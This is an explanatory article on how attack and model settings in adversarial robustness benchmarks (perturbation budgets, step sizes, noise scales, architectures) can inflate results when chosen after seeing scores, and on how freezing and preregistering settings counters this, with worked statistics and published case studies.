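# Fixing Attack and Model Settings Before a Robustness Benchmark Is Run

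## What does a robustness benchmark let the researcher choose, and what does freezing mean?

A robustness benchmark is a standard test of how much an AI model's performance falls when someone disturbs its inputs, for example by attacking them or adding noise. Researchers use these tests to compare models and to check whether a new defence works. The score depends on both the model and the settings the researcher picks, such as the size of the disturbance and the effort that goes into the attack. A researcher who picks the settings after seeing the scores can end up reporting an advantage that does not exist. One remedy, which medical researchers and psychologists adopted earlier, is to fix the settings before the test and keep a dated record of them.

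### One classifier and one attack

An image classifier might sort the small photographs in CIFAR-10, a public collection common in this research, into ten classes such as aeroplane, cat and truck. Its clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images it labels correctly. A classifier with high clean accuracy can still fail badly when someone deliberately alters the images, and changes too small for a person to notice are often enough to cause this.

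Any claim about robustness needs a threat model, which sets out what the attacker knows, what they may change and what resources they may use. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind a public leaderboard of image classifiers, assumes an attacker who knows the model completely. Under the most common rule, the attacker may change every colour value in the image, but none by more than ε (epsilon), the perturbation budget. The CIFAR-10 leaderboard for this rule uses ε = 8/255, so each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may change by at most 8. For ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, ε is 4/255. An attacker also has a compute budget, a limit on computation or on the number of attempts.

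Strictly, a model is robust on an image only if it answers correctly for every change the budget allows. Nobody can check them all for a network of useful size. In practice, researchers run a stated attack and report robust accuracy as the share of test items the model still gets right. The attack success rate is the share of items on which the attack achieves its stated goal. As Croce and colleagues point out, measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the true value, since a better attack might break more images. A badly tuned attack therefore makes a model look more robust than it is.

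A robust accuracy means very little without its ε. *SORA* (2026), a paper on training classifiers with attacked images, reports a classifier with 79.9% clean accuracy and 48.6% robust accuracy after training at ε = 8/255. The same method gave 87.9% and 66.9% at 4/255, and 67.7% and 27.1% at 16/255.

Most attacks search in repeated steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argued for projected gradient descent (PGD) as the strongest attack that relies only on gradients. The gradient gives, for each colour value, the direction that increases the model's error. PGD starts from a random point within the budget, moves every colour value a small distance in that direction, pulls back anything that has left the allowed range, and repeats. With y for the correct label and L for the error, one step is

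xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign ∇L(xₜ, y) )

where α is the step size and Π is the pulling back to within ε of the original image. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) has a compact notation for what the researcher must choose: PG(η, τ, ρ) is an attack with step size η, τ steps and ρ restarts, a restart being a fresh search from another random point. An image counts as correct there only if no step of any restart fools the model.

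The step size and number of restarts can change an attack's measured success even when ε stays the same. In *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, a ten-step attack at ε = 8/255 (about 0.031) had a success rate, as RAID defines it, of 64.8% with a step size of 0.01. The rate was 40.1% with a step size of 0.05, which is larger than ε. At ε = 16/255 the best step size was 0.03, so a step size that works well for one ε may not suit another. Restarts had a smaller effect in *ME-Net* (2019), where adding more of them lowered an earlier classifier's robust accuracy from 43.8% to 41.9%.

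Croce and colleagues remove some of these choices by running AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks with no step size to tune. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) calls AutoAttack the de facto standard for robustness benchmarking. Because a fixed attack can miss weaknesses, Croce and colleagues also welcome adaptive attacks for their leaderboard, which are designed or tuned against the particular defence under test.

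### Three things that go by the name of noise

Noise scale means the size of random noise, usually its standard deviation σ (sigma). An unexplained "σ = 0.25" in a paper can refer to noise used in the test, in training or in the defence itself, which are different choices.

In a corruption test, the researcher degrades the test images with noise, blur and the like, and measures accuracy on the result without searching for the worst case. Croce and colleagues score such tests by averaging over types and severities of corruption. A good score is little evidence of robustness to attacks. As a control, *RAID* includes random noise of the same maximum size as its attack. The noise had a success rate of 9.8 to 15.9%, compared with 64.8 to 86.8% for the attack.

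Training noise is part of how the model is made. The developer adds it to the training images so that the model learns to cope with it, and it need not be present when the model is in use.

Noise at prediction is part of the defence. The best-known case is randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, define as follows. Take an ordinary classifier f, add Gaussian noise to the image, and return the class that f is most likely to give over many random draws. They proved that the answer cannot change for any alteration of total size (the square root of the summed squared pixel changes) below

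R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

where p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the most likely class and the runner-up under the noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. A larger σ multiplies the radius R directly. It also drowns the picture, which tends to lower p_A. In their method Cohen and colleagues train f with noise of the same σ, so one number sets both the training noise and the prediction noise.

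Their summary of the ImageNet results has a column headed "best σ", where σ is the noise scale. It gives 0.25 for a radius of 0.5, 0.50 for radii of 1.0 and 2.0, and 1.00 for a radius of 3.0, while accuracy on clean images drops from 67% to 44%. Filling in this column requires first computing the results at several noise scales. The table is a fair account of what smoothing can reach, and the heading makes the selection clear. But the four results come from three noise scales, so no single classifier in the table has all of them.

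### The less visible choices

The architecture, meaning the type and size of the network, is one of the larger choices. Mądry and colleagues found that withstanding strong attacks takes more network capacity than classifying clean images, so a defence may look useless on a small network and good on a large one. The researcher also chooses the training data, the length of training, and the attack that supplies the training examples. Random seeds fix the initial weights and the starting points of the attack. Even with all of these fixed, results can vary between runs. *Fluently Lying* (2026), a study of attacks on object detectors, reports that clean performance varied by up to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1 because some graphics-processor operations are not deterministic.

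Attacks take a lot of computation, so researchers often test on part of the data. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) cites an earlier project that used 1,000 samples per dataset for this reason. Researchers also choose which samples to use. The object-detector study took the first 1,000 images by ID, which is a good rule because it leaves the researcher nothing to pick.

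Researchers also disagree about what counts as a successful attack. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) objects that some papers report the success rate at a fixed ε and others the median size of change needed to fool the model, which makes the results hard to compare. The success rates from the detector benchmark above are percentage falls in AUROC, a measure of how well a detector separates real images from generated ones, rather than shares of images.

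Researchers also choose how to handle runs that crash. Repeating failed runs until one works, or leaving them out without saying so, can change the result. In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026), one cell of the experiment kept failing. Before the fifth and last attempt, the researchers wrote down that they would record the cell as missing if it failed again, and they did so when it failed.

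A configuration is one complete choice of all these settings. The object-detector study's configuration includes ε values of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, ten steps of size ε/4, and the same attack settings for every model.

### A running example

In an invented example, a team defends an image classifier by adding random noise to each image at prediction and training the network with noise of the same size. The team is considering four noise scales (σ = 0.06, 0.12, 0.25 and 0.50, with colour values from 0 to 1), three perturbation budgets (ε = 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255) and three architectures (a small convolutional network, a large one and a vision transformer), which gives 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 configurations. In each, it compares the defended classifier with one that has the same architecture and is trained the same way but without noise, to see which has the higher robust accuracy. Both are tested on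 the same 1,000 images, so each image changes a classifier's accuracy by 0.1 percentage points.

Thirty-six is a low count because it assumes everything else is fixed. If the team also had to choose between two step sizes and two numbers of restarts, the count would be 144.

The team can't rely on a leaderboard to settle these choices either. Croce and colleagues exclude classifiers with random components from theirs, partly because noise makes standard attacks much less effective without necessarily making the model more robust. The prediction for one image may also differ from run to run, which changes even the definition of robust accuracy. The team therefore has to decide how many random draws go into each prediction and how the attack should handle the noise.

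### Where the idea came from

The worry about choices of this kind is older than robustness benchmarks. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, gave the name "researcher degrees of freedom" to the decisions a scientist makes while collecting and analysing data: when to stop, whom to exclude, which measures to compare. To show the danger they ran a real experiment with an impossible result. Twenty students listened either to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or to an instrumental piece, and then gave their birth dates. After adjustment for the age of their fathers, the Beatles group was nearly a year and a half younger, with p = 0.040. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no effect, and 0.05 is the usual threshold.)

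That account was true, but it left out that the researchers had tested 34 students, played a children's song to a third group, collected a dozen or so other measures, and checked the result after roughly every ten participants. Without the adjustment for father's age, p was 0.33. In simulations on pure noise, Simmons and colleagues found that each of four common freedoms, used alone, raised the false-positive rate from the nominal 5% to between 7.7% and 12.6%, and that all four together raised it to 60.7%.

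They mainly proposed disclosure, with authors listing every measure and condition and reporting results with and without exclusions. Only the rule for ending data collection had to be set in advance.

Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, describe a problem that can arise even when a researcher does only one analysis. They write a test as T(y; φ), where y is the data and φ is the set of analysis choices. A researcher may fix φ in advance, or may compute the test for many values of φ and report the best, which they call fishing. They think the most common case is in between, T(y; φ(y)), where the researcher does one analysis but would have done a different one had the data come out differently. Each choice seems natural at the time, and the researcher can honestly deny having fished. The forking paths are the many defensible analyses that the researcher could have done.

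The invented team could do this without running all 36 configurations. It might try σ = 0.50 on the small network, see poor scores, reason that so much noise must be destroying the images, and move to 0.25. This is sensible engineering, but it is also post-hoc selection, the general term for choosing what to run, keep or report after seeing scores.

Gelman and Loken wrote that preregistration hardly seemed possible for most of their own projects, because their best hypotheses came from looking at data, and because much of their data, such as election results, was already familiar. They thought it might suit fields where new data are easy to get. Benchmarks fall somewhere in between. A team can use more compute to train new models with new seeds, but the standard test images are already familiar to researchers in this field, as past elections are to political scientists.

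In psychology, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) went further than disclosure by recommending preregistration, which they defined as specifying the manipulations, measures and main analyses before collecting any data. They called it a more verifiable form of disclosure. Preregistration workshops began in 2020 at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) compared the search over hyperparameters (settings such as σ that training does not learn) to psychologists' flexible analyses, and suggested that researchers declare the search space or the tuning method in advance.

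### Freezing, preregistering and reporting

Freezing means fixing settings before anyone on the team has seen a score that could influence the choice. Preregistration is a dated record of the frozen settings and the planned analysis, made before the evaluation so that other people can check the timing. Reporting the settings afterwards neither fixes them in advance nor shows when they were chosen. Suppose the invented team runs all 36 configurations, picks the best and publishes all of its settings, including the seed. Another laboratory could reproduce the score exactly without knowing that the team had also run 35 other configurations.

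Researchers can freeze a protocol without leaving a record that outsiders can check. *Quantifying Protocol-Induced Uncertainty in Comparative Predictive-Model Evaluation* (2026), a study of air-pollution forecasts, fixed and dated its protocol before selecting the data for its confirmation run. It states that third parties cannot verify that its criteria came first, because it did not use an external registry. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) gives the time of its freeze to the second and a digital fingerprint of the file, but states that the time is recorded only in a private repository.

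Depositing a plan publicly does not by itself keep researchers from seeing results early. *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn* (2026) had a publicly deposited plan before its sixty models were trained, and the plan barred any evaluation until all sixty had finished. But the software evaluated each model as it was completed, so the researchers had seen outcomes before they corrected an error in one of the planned denominators and reached a verdict. The paper discloses this and reports no change to the science in response to the early results.

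Simmons and colleagues wrote that preregistration lets authors "irrefutably demonstrate" that they did not tailor their key analyses to the data, which is about right when the data do not yet exist. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) comes close to the ideal. Its researchers tried 11 configurations on 14 existing language models, registered the full protocol on 25 March 2026, and then applied it to six models released later, so nobody could have seen those results early. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) registered a reanalysis of attack results that another group had already published. The registration shows when the plan was made, but readers have to take the researchers' word that they had not already examined the outcomes.

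Researchers can still explore settings before freezing them. The 14 existing models served as a pilot run, a trial on separate data that researchers use to choose settings before the freeze. Any later departure from a preregistered plan is a deviation, which the researchers should log and explain. A team with no good reason to prefer one configuration can commit in advance to running and reporting all the reasonable ones, which is called a multiverse analysis. The invented team would then publish 36 comparisons, including the ones in which the defence lost.

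## How does choosing settings after seeing the scores create a false result?

Suppose the invented team's noise defence does nothing. With unlimited test images, the defended and undefended classifiers would have the same robust accuracy in all 36 configurations. But when the team tests on only 1,000 images, some comparisons will favour the defence by chance, and if the team reports the best result after seeing them all, it will usually report an advantage.

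### The best of 36 results

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items in a test as a random sample from a much larger population that nobody sees. The standard error is the typical distance between the score on the sample and the score on the whole population. For items that a model gets either right or wrong, it is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the share correct and n is the number of items. At 50% robust accuracy on 1,000 images, this comes to 1.58 percentage points.

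Each of the team's results is a difference between two classifiers tested on the same images. Images that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other, so part of the luck cancels. With r for the correlation between the two classifiers' results, Miller gives the standard error of the difference as

SE(A − B) = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 · r · SE_A · SE_B )

If r is 0.5 and both classifiers have a standard error of 1.58 points, the difference between their scores also has a standard error of 1.58 points. If r were zero, it would be 2.24 points.

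A single comparison of two equally good classifiers gives an average advantage of zero. But the largest of 36 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 2.12 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 1.58 points, the best of the team's 36 results would therefore show an average advantage of 2.12 × 1.58 = 3.35 points for a defence that does nothing.

The excess grows slowly with the number of candidates. It is 1.16 standard errors for 5 candidates, 1.87 for 20 and 2.25 for 50, calculated from a table in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026). A search over 5 candidates therefore already produces about half the excess of a search over 50. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026), a study of 2,047 data sets, found that choosing the best configuration by its test score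 systematically inflated results when there were about five or more configurations.

The team might look for a statistically significant win instead of the largest one. Say it tests each comparison at the 5% level, counting only results in favour of the defence. A useless defence then has a 95% chance of not winning any given comparison. If the 36 comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false win is

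1 − 0.95³⁶ ≈ 0.84

or 84%. With a two-sided test, which spends half of its 5% on results against the defence, the chance is still 60%.

### What sharing the images does

The 36 comparisons are not independent, because they all use the same 1,000 images. Suppose that every pair of results has the same correlation ρ. The error in result i, measured in standard errors, is then

Zᵢ = √ρ · C + √(1 − ρ) · Eᵢ

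where C is luck common to all 36 results and Eᵢ belongs to result i alone. The common part moves every result up or down together, so it has no influence on which one comes out on top, and it averages zero. Only Eᵢ helps a result to win. The average excess of the best result therefore shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ). The chance of a false win falls too.

| Correlation ρ between results | Average excess of the best of 36 | Chance of at least one false win |
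|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.35 points | 84% |
| 0.5 | 2.37 points | 42% |
| 0.8 | 1.50 points | 22% |
| 1 | 0 | 5% |

Image classifiers tend to make the same mistakes. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet classifiers in pairs. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. Those figures imply a correlation of roughly 0.6 between their scores.

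The team can't look up 0.6 in the table, though, because its results are differences, and subtracting the undefended classifier's score has already removed much of the luck that the classifiers share. The results are still correlated, largely because the team compares all four noise scales with the same undefended classifier and can test one trained network at all three perturbation budgets. The chance of a false win is therefore below 84%, but the team would need its image-by-image results to work out how far below.

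Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, measured the effect in Orcetra, a program they wrote to search for a good prediction model within a time limit. Orcetra scored every candidate on the test data and reported the best score. Using a formula that assumes independent errors, they estimated that this inflated the score by up to 1.30 percentage points. When they logged every candidate's score, they measured an inflation of 0.27 points. They attribute the gap mainly to the candidates sharing the same test data, and partly to measuring against an already well-chosen model.

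Even this small inflation mattered for close comparisons. On 104 data sets, Orcetra beat two rival programs 37.5% of the time when it chose its model on the test data, and 32.7% of the time when it chose on separate validation data with everything else unchanged.

Testing every setting on the same images is still good practice. Viakhirev and colleagues chose among eight configurations of one language model using 64 test questions. When all eight answered the same 64 questions, the winner's score exceeded the true accuracy of the best configuration by 3.09 points on average. When each configuration got its own eight questions, the excess was 18.87 points, partly because a score from eight questions is less precise than one from 64.

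The experiment also shows why it is pessimistic to assume that all candidates are equally good. With shared questions, the largest error among the eight configurations averaged 5.15 points, while the actual excess was 3.09 points. The excess was smaller because a weak configuration needs some luck just to match a strong one's score.

### Luck and favourable conditions

The effect described so far comes from selecting on chance, and it shrinks as the test grows. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) proves that, among equally good models on a leaderboard, the winner's excess falls in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of test items. If the invented team used all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images instead of 1,000, its 3.35 points would become 1.06. Getting below half a point would take about 45,000 images.

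For comparison, Xu and colleagues examined the scores of 173 models on SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 programming tasks. They estimated that the leading score of 79.2% was 0.9 points too high. In 2025 the record rose 13 times, by a median of 0.8 points, so many of the increases were smaller than the estimated excess. Keeping the tasks secret would not reduce this excess, because it comes from testing on a limited number of tasks.

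More images do not remove luck in training. In one of Viakhirev and colleagues' experiments, sixteen copies of a classifier differed only in their random seeds, yet their accuracies on the full set of items spanned 2.4 points. The best copy is better on those items, but its score is weak evidence about the method that produced it. If the invented team trains one network per configuration, it needs more training runs as well as more images.

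Selection can also mislead when the gain is not due to luck. Suppose the defence raises robust accuracy by 4 points for the small network at ε = 2/255, whatever the noise scale, and lowers it by 1 point in the other 32 configurations. Average robust accuracy over all 36 then falls slightly. A team that finds the favourable configurations and writes that its defence "improves robust accuracy by 4 points" has measured the gain correctly but overstated how widely it applies. Using 100,000 images would reduce the standard error to 0.16 points but would not remove the 4-point gain. The remedy is to report the other 32 comparisons or to limit the claim to small networks and small budgets.

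Pawel, Kook and Reeve (2023), in *Pitfalls and Potentials in Simulation Studies*, deliberately produced a false result by choosing settings after seeing the scores. They invented a prediction method called AINET by modifying a standard method, the elastic net, and expected no benefit from the change. In a preregistered comparison on simulated data, the two methods performed almost identically. The researchers then altered the simulated data until AINET beat logistic regression, another standard method. This happened when few variables mattered, one effect was non-linear and there was little data relative to the number of variables. AINET still hardly improved on the elastic net, so they dropped the elastic net from the comparison and reported only the conditions that favoured AINET.

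Each of their simulations used 10,000 test observations, and they could have generated more. More data would have made the estimates more precise, but it would not have added the missing competitor or the unreported conditions to the results.

The team can separate luck from favourable conditions by running the winning configuration again on fresh images. An advantage due to luck in the images will tend to disappear, while one due to favourable conditions will remain. Running the other configurations shows how far the advantage extends. A winning result often combines both. In the example with the favourable corner, the best of the 36 results would average about 5.6 points if the errors were independent, of which 4 are real under those conditions and 1.6 are luck.

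### When the team runs only one analysis

The calculations above are for a team that ran all 36 comparisons. The forking paths that Gelman and Loken describe can raise the error rate even when a team runs only one comparison.

Suppose the team evaluates a single configuration of its useless defence. Before calculating any statistics, it looks through the results and notices that the defence seems to help with animals, which make up six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. This seems plausible because noise might mask the fine fur textures that an attack exploits. The team runs its significance test on the animal classes only and gets a significant result. If the four vehicle classes had looked better, it would have tested those instead, and it could have found a reason involving sharp edges.

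If the team always tests whichever group shows the clearer advantage, its chance of a false win is 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%, almost twice the stated 5%, even though it calculates only one p-value. Gelman and Loken give an example with the same structure, in which a researcher expects political context to affect performance on a mathematics test and could find the effect among men only, among women only, or in the difference between them. In a 2018 blog post, *Forking paths come from choices in data processing*, Gelman adds that the problem of multiple comparisons remains as long as the data influenced which comparison the researcher made.

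This criticism is awkward to make because it depends on what the team would have done with data it never saw, and Gelman and Loken concede that it might seem unfair. But a 5% error rate describes how often a procedure fails over many possible data sets, and the procedure includes how the team chooses what to test. If the team would have tested animals whatever the results looked like, its error rate is 5%, but readers usually cannot tell whether it would have. In *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021) suspect that researchers often make benchmark choices after seeing results, though they think very few intend to cheat.

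Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, found a way to put a limit on this bias without counting the analyses a researcher ran. Let φ stand for all the results the researcher could have reported, T for the choice of which one to report, and σ for the size of the random error in each result (here, the standard error and not a noise scale). They proved that

|average bias| ≤ σ · √( 2 · I(T; φ) )

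where I(T; φ), the mutual information, measures how strongly the choice depends on the results, including their random errors. A choice between two options can carry at most ln 2 of mutual information, which limits the bias to 1.18 standard errors. (Reporting the better of two independent results gives an actual bias of 0.56.) For a choice among 36 the limit is 2.68 standard errors, compared with the actual 2.12 for the best of 36. The relevant options are all those the researcher might have chosen, including the ones they never ran.

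In theory, choosing step by step can lead to larger errors than choosing from a fixed list. Mania and colleagues cite the standard result that when a researcher fixes k models in advance and tests them on n items, the largest error is on the order of √(log k / n). A researcher who uses each score to design the next model can push the error as high as √(k / n). For 36 models and 1,000 images, the second bound is about three times the first, ignoring constants. Mania and colleagues also point to studies in which image benchmarks have held up much better than this worst case, and they offer the similarity of the models as one explanation.

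### Why freezing works

The score of configuration c is S_c = μ_c + e_c, its true value plus an error. For every configuration, the error averages zero over repeated samples of images. A team that chooses after seeing the scores tends to pick a configuration with a positive error, so the error of the chosen configuration averages more than zero. If the team chooses beforehand, the errors can't influence its choice, and the average stays at zero. In Russo and Zou's formula, the mutual information between the choice and the scores is then zero, and so is the bias.

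For the same reason, choosing a comparison without regard to the scores restores the error rate of a significance test. If the defence is useless, each comparison has a 5% chance of a false win, so the one the team chooses also has a 5% chance. This holds even if the choice is a poor one or the team draws lots.

The team can use a pilot run on other images to choose its settings without biasing the final scores, as long as it does not choose again after seeing those scores. Russo and Zou's argument also covers this case, in which a researcher explores one part of the data and reports results from a separate, statistically independent part.

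Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, describe the same thing as the difference between asking which candidate happened to score best on the items used in the search and asking how well the whole procedure of searching and then using the winner would perform on new items. When the researcher fixes the system before seeing any test items, there is no search, and the two questions have the same answer.

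The argument applies only to choices that the team has frozen. Russo and Zou describe an imaginary scientist, Alice, who has data on weight loss and on the activity of 2,000 genes. She decides in advance which weight change to study, then reports the gene with the strongest correlation. Her result is still biased, because she chose the gene after seeing the data. Similarly, the invented team could freeze a plan to run all 36 comparisons and announce the best one. It would follow its plan and still report an average advantage of up to 3.35 points for a useless defence. The plan has to name the deciding comparison or allow for the number of comparisons. The simplest allowance is to test each one at 5%/36, or about 0.14%, which keeps the chance of any false win at or below 5% however the comparisons are correlated.

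Freezing the settings therefore guarantees only that selection adds no bias and that a correctly designed test has its stated error rate. The score from a single frozen comparison can still be wrong by a point or two in either direction, and about 5 in every 100 useless defences will still pass the test. If the standard error covers only the random choice of test images, the 5% applies to the two trained networks and leaves out random variation in training. The frozen configuration may also be unrepresentative. A team that already suspects its defence works best on small networks can freeze a small network and get its 4 points without breaking any rule. An attack with a badly chosen step size is also just as weak when the team chose that size in advance.

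### Either side can gain

Choosing settings after seeing the scores can favour an attack as much as it favoured the defence in the examples so far, because the lowest of 36 results is, on average, as far below the true value as the highest is above it. If 36 classifiers all have a true robust accuracy of 50%, with independent errors, researchers promoting a defence could report the highest score, which averages 53.35%, while those promoting an attack could report the lowest, which averages 46.65%. Their reported scores would differ by an average of 6.7 points, even though both came from the same 36 runs.

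Favourable conditions can also help either side. A defence looks better against an attack with too few steps or, as in the RAID benchmark, a poor step size, and an attack looks better against a defence with an unsuitable noise scale or a network that is too small. Taking the strongest of several attacks is different, because robust accuracy is meant to describe the worst case. Researchers can also make their own method look better by tuning it carefully and leaving its competitors at their default settings, which Pawel and colleagues list as a questionable practice.

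Researchers can give their own method better conditions without meaning to. Orcetra, a program by Zhang and Zhao, had a limit of 60 seconds per data set, but it checked the time only between candidates, so a candidate that was already running could exceed the limit. Orcetra used a median of 120 seconds, while its two competitors used 62 and 70. Zhang and Zhao then enforced the limit from outside, gave each program an equal share of the machine and stopped using the test data to select models. On the data sets they reran, Orcetra's share of wins fell from 59.4% to 34.3%, and it no longer beat either competitor by a statistically significant margin. Selecting models on the test data accounted for about 5 of those 25 percentage points, and Zhang and Zhao attribute most of the rest to unequal computing time.

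## How far can settings alone change a benchmark's verdict?

In the last section, chance variation across 36 configurations gave a useless defence an average advantage of 3.35 points. Published experiments show that settings can change results much more, sometimes by 50 points or more, and can turn the best of several methods into the worst. Most of these experiments show only how much post-hoc selection could change a result, because the researchers ran many settings and reported them all. Showing that someone selected settings after seeing the results requires knowing which settings they tried and why they chose the ones they reported, and few papers include that information.

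### One set of results, 288 rankings

Nießl and colleagues examined how the ranking in a 2020 benchmark by Herrmann and colleagues would change under other reasonable choices. The benchmark had compared 13 methods for predicting how long cancer patients survive, using 18 data sets of clinical and molecular measurements. Two researchers worked on both papers.

The reanalysis varied four choices without rerunning any of the methods. It used either all 18 data sets or one of eight subsets, such as the data sets with the fewest patients. It also varied the performance measure (two options), how to fill in a score when a method crashed (four options), and how to combine scores across data sets (four options), for a total of 9 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 288 combinations.

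Eight of the 13 methods came first under at least one combination, and four others reached second place. The remaining method, Kaplan-Meier, uses no information about the individual patient, yet it reached third. Ten of the 13 came last, or tied for last, under some combination.

Changes in rank exaggerate the effect of the settings. Nießl and colleagues point out that many of the performance differences were small, so a slight change in score could move a method several places. The ranking still had some consistency, since a method that used only the clinical data came first or second in about half of the combinations. They also warn against generalising from this one benchmark.

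The performance measure and the choice of data sets mattered most. The rankings changed much less under the C-index, which checks only whether a method puts patients in the right order of risk, than under the other measure, which also checks the predicted probabilities. When Nießl and colleagues ranked the methods on random selections of 1 to 17 data sets, the most extreme rankings came from selections with only a few.

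Nobody would try all 288 combinations without meaning to cheat, so Nießl and colleagues also simulated a more ordinary search. Starting from the original settings, they took one method, chose the rule for crashed runs that gave it the best rank, and kept that rule. They then did the same for the way of combining scores, the performance measure and the data sets, leaving the changes a researcher would find hardest to justify until last. They repeated this search for every method, examining no more than 16 of the 288 rankings each time. For eight of the 13 methods, the search still found the best rank that any combination could give, and for three more it ended one place short. Eleven methods needed changes to at most two of the four choices.

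The reanalysis measures how much a researcher with a favourite method could have gained by choosing settings that favour it. It was not meant to question Herrmann and colleagues' results, and there is no sign that they chose their settings this way.

### A method designed to have no advantage

Pawel and colleagues carried out the selection as a demonstration, using AINET, a prediction method they invented. Their preregistered test compared AINET with logistic regression, the elastic net, the adaptive elastic net and a random forest in 128 simulated conditions, with between 100 and 5,000 patients and varying amounts of data per variable. In the conditions they present as representative, AINET consistently beat only the adaptive elastic net.

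They then changed the simulated data, dropped the elastic net and reported only some of the conditions, as the last section described. The demonstration is uncomfortable because each step would be easy to defend. Without the elastic net, the comparison still included a simpler method, a more flexible one and one of about the same flexibility, which sounds like a sensible selection. The method of similar flexibility was the adaptive elastic net, the only competitor that AINET had already beaten. A researcher could justify the missing conditions by saying that journals want short articles, or by describing AINET in hindsight as a method for data with many variables and few patients.

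A reviewer might notice that the elastic net is missing and ask for it. But Pawel and colleagues note that without a preregistered protocol, a reviewer cannot know whether the researchers switched performance measures during the study.

This is real post-hoc selection, but the researchers staged it, so it doesn't show how often others do the same. Simulations also make such selection unusually easy, because a researcher can generate new data in minutes. A team testing image classifiers has to use the standard images, although it has more freedom in choosing the attack.

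### Noise scale

Randomized smoothing shows why a single noise scale can't be best for every purpose. The formula in the first section gives the radius R within which a smoothed classifier's answer cannot change. If every noisy copy of the image that does not get the top class counts towards the runner-up, then p_B = 1 − p_A and the formula becomes

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A)

To guarantee a given radius, the classifier must therefore give the same answer on at least a share Φ(R/σ) of the noisy copies:

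| Radius to guarantee | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.50 | σ = 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 97.7% | 84.1% | 69.1% |
| 1.0 | 99.997% | 97.7% | 84.1% |
| 2.0 | over 99.9999% | 99.997% | 97.7% |
| 3.0 | over 99.9999% | over 99.9999% | 99.87% |

To certify a radius of 1.0, a classifier with σ = 0.25 has to give the same answer on almost every noisy copy of an image, while one with σ = 1.00 has to do so on only 84% of them. But noise at σ = 1.00 obscures much more of the image, so the classifier with σ = 0.25 can easily do better at a radius of 0.5.

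The number of random draws also matters, because researchers estimate p_A from a sample. Showing with 99.9% confidence that p_A is at least 99.997% takes about 218,000 draws per image, all with the same answer. With σ = 0.25, a team that stops at 100,000 draws would score zero at a radius of 1.0, however good its network is.

In the "best σ" column described in the first section, Cohen and colleagues chose σ according to the scores, and the column's label says so openly. It would be unfair to compare its four results with those of a rival method that had to use one setting throughout.

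*Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) presents a more recent defence and gives examples with several attacks. The attacker cannot see inside the classifier but can send it up to 10,000 images and read the scores it gives to each class. The defence multiplies all the scores by a random positive number at each query. This gives the attacker misleading feedback but does not change the top class, so clean accuracy stays the same. The paper compares this defence with others that add noise to the image, the scores, or the network's internal features.

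The paper that proposed the feature-noise defence reported how much it reduced accuracy, but not the σ used. Dashtbani and colleagues therefore searched for a σ for each of their four classifiers and kept the one that held up best against most of the attacks. The chosen values were 0.35, 0.7, 2.5 and 3.0, so the largest was almost nine times the smallest. This is post-hoc selection, but they disclosed it and it favoured a competitor, which makes their own defence's advantage more convincing. Using a single σ would probably have been worse, since it would have suited some of the classifiers badly. In describing the search, they do not give the other values they tried or specify which images they used.

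The image-noise defence was tested at both noise scales its inventors had proposed, 0.01 and 0.02. On one network, a WideResNet, the NES attack succeeded on 100% of images at the smaller scale, the same as with no defence. At the larger scale it succeeded on 78.3%, the lowest rate of any defence in that comparison, so doubling the noise scale moved the defence from last place to first. The new defence's rate was 79.6%, a difference well within sampling error for 1,000 images, but the drop of almost 22 points from doubling the scale is too large to be sampling error. The larger scale reduced clean accuracy by 3.95 points, compared with 1.06 for the smaller one.

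The same doubling of the noise scale, from 0.01 to 0.02, weakened the defence against an attack called Bandit, whose success rate on the same network rose from 49.5% to 59.1%. A researcher who wanted to beat this defence could test it at 0.01 against NES or at 0.02 against Bandit, and either choice would have a precedent in the literature. Dashtbani and colleagues reported both noise scales against all five attacks, so they did not select their settings this way.

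Their own defence also depends on its settings. On a ResNet-18 network, the success rate of the Square attack (a random search using square patches) ranged from 49.8% to 88.5%, depending on the distribution of the random multiplier. That 39-point range is larger than the 23-point lead that their better setting had over the best competitor under this attack in the main comparison on the same network. They write that the uniform distribution worked "surprisingly well", which suggests that they chose it after seeing some scores. They did not simply pick the setting with the lowest attack success rate, which was a normal distribution.

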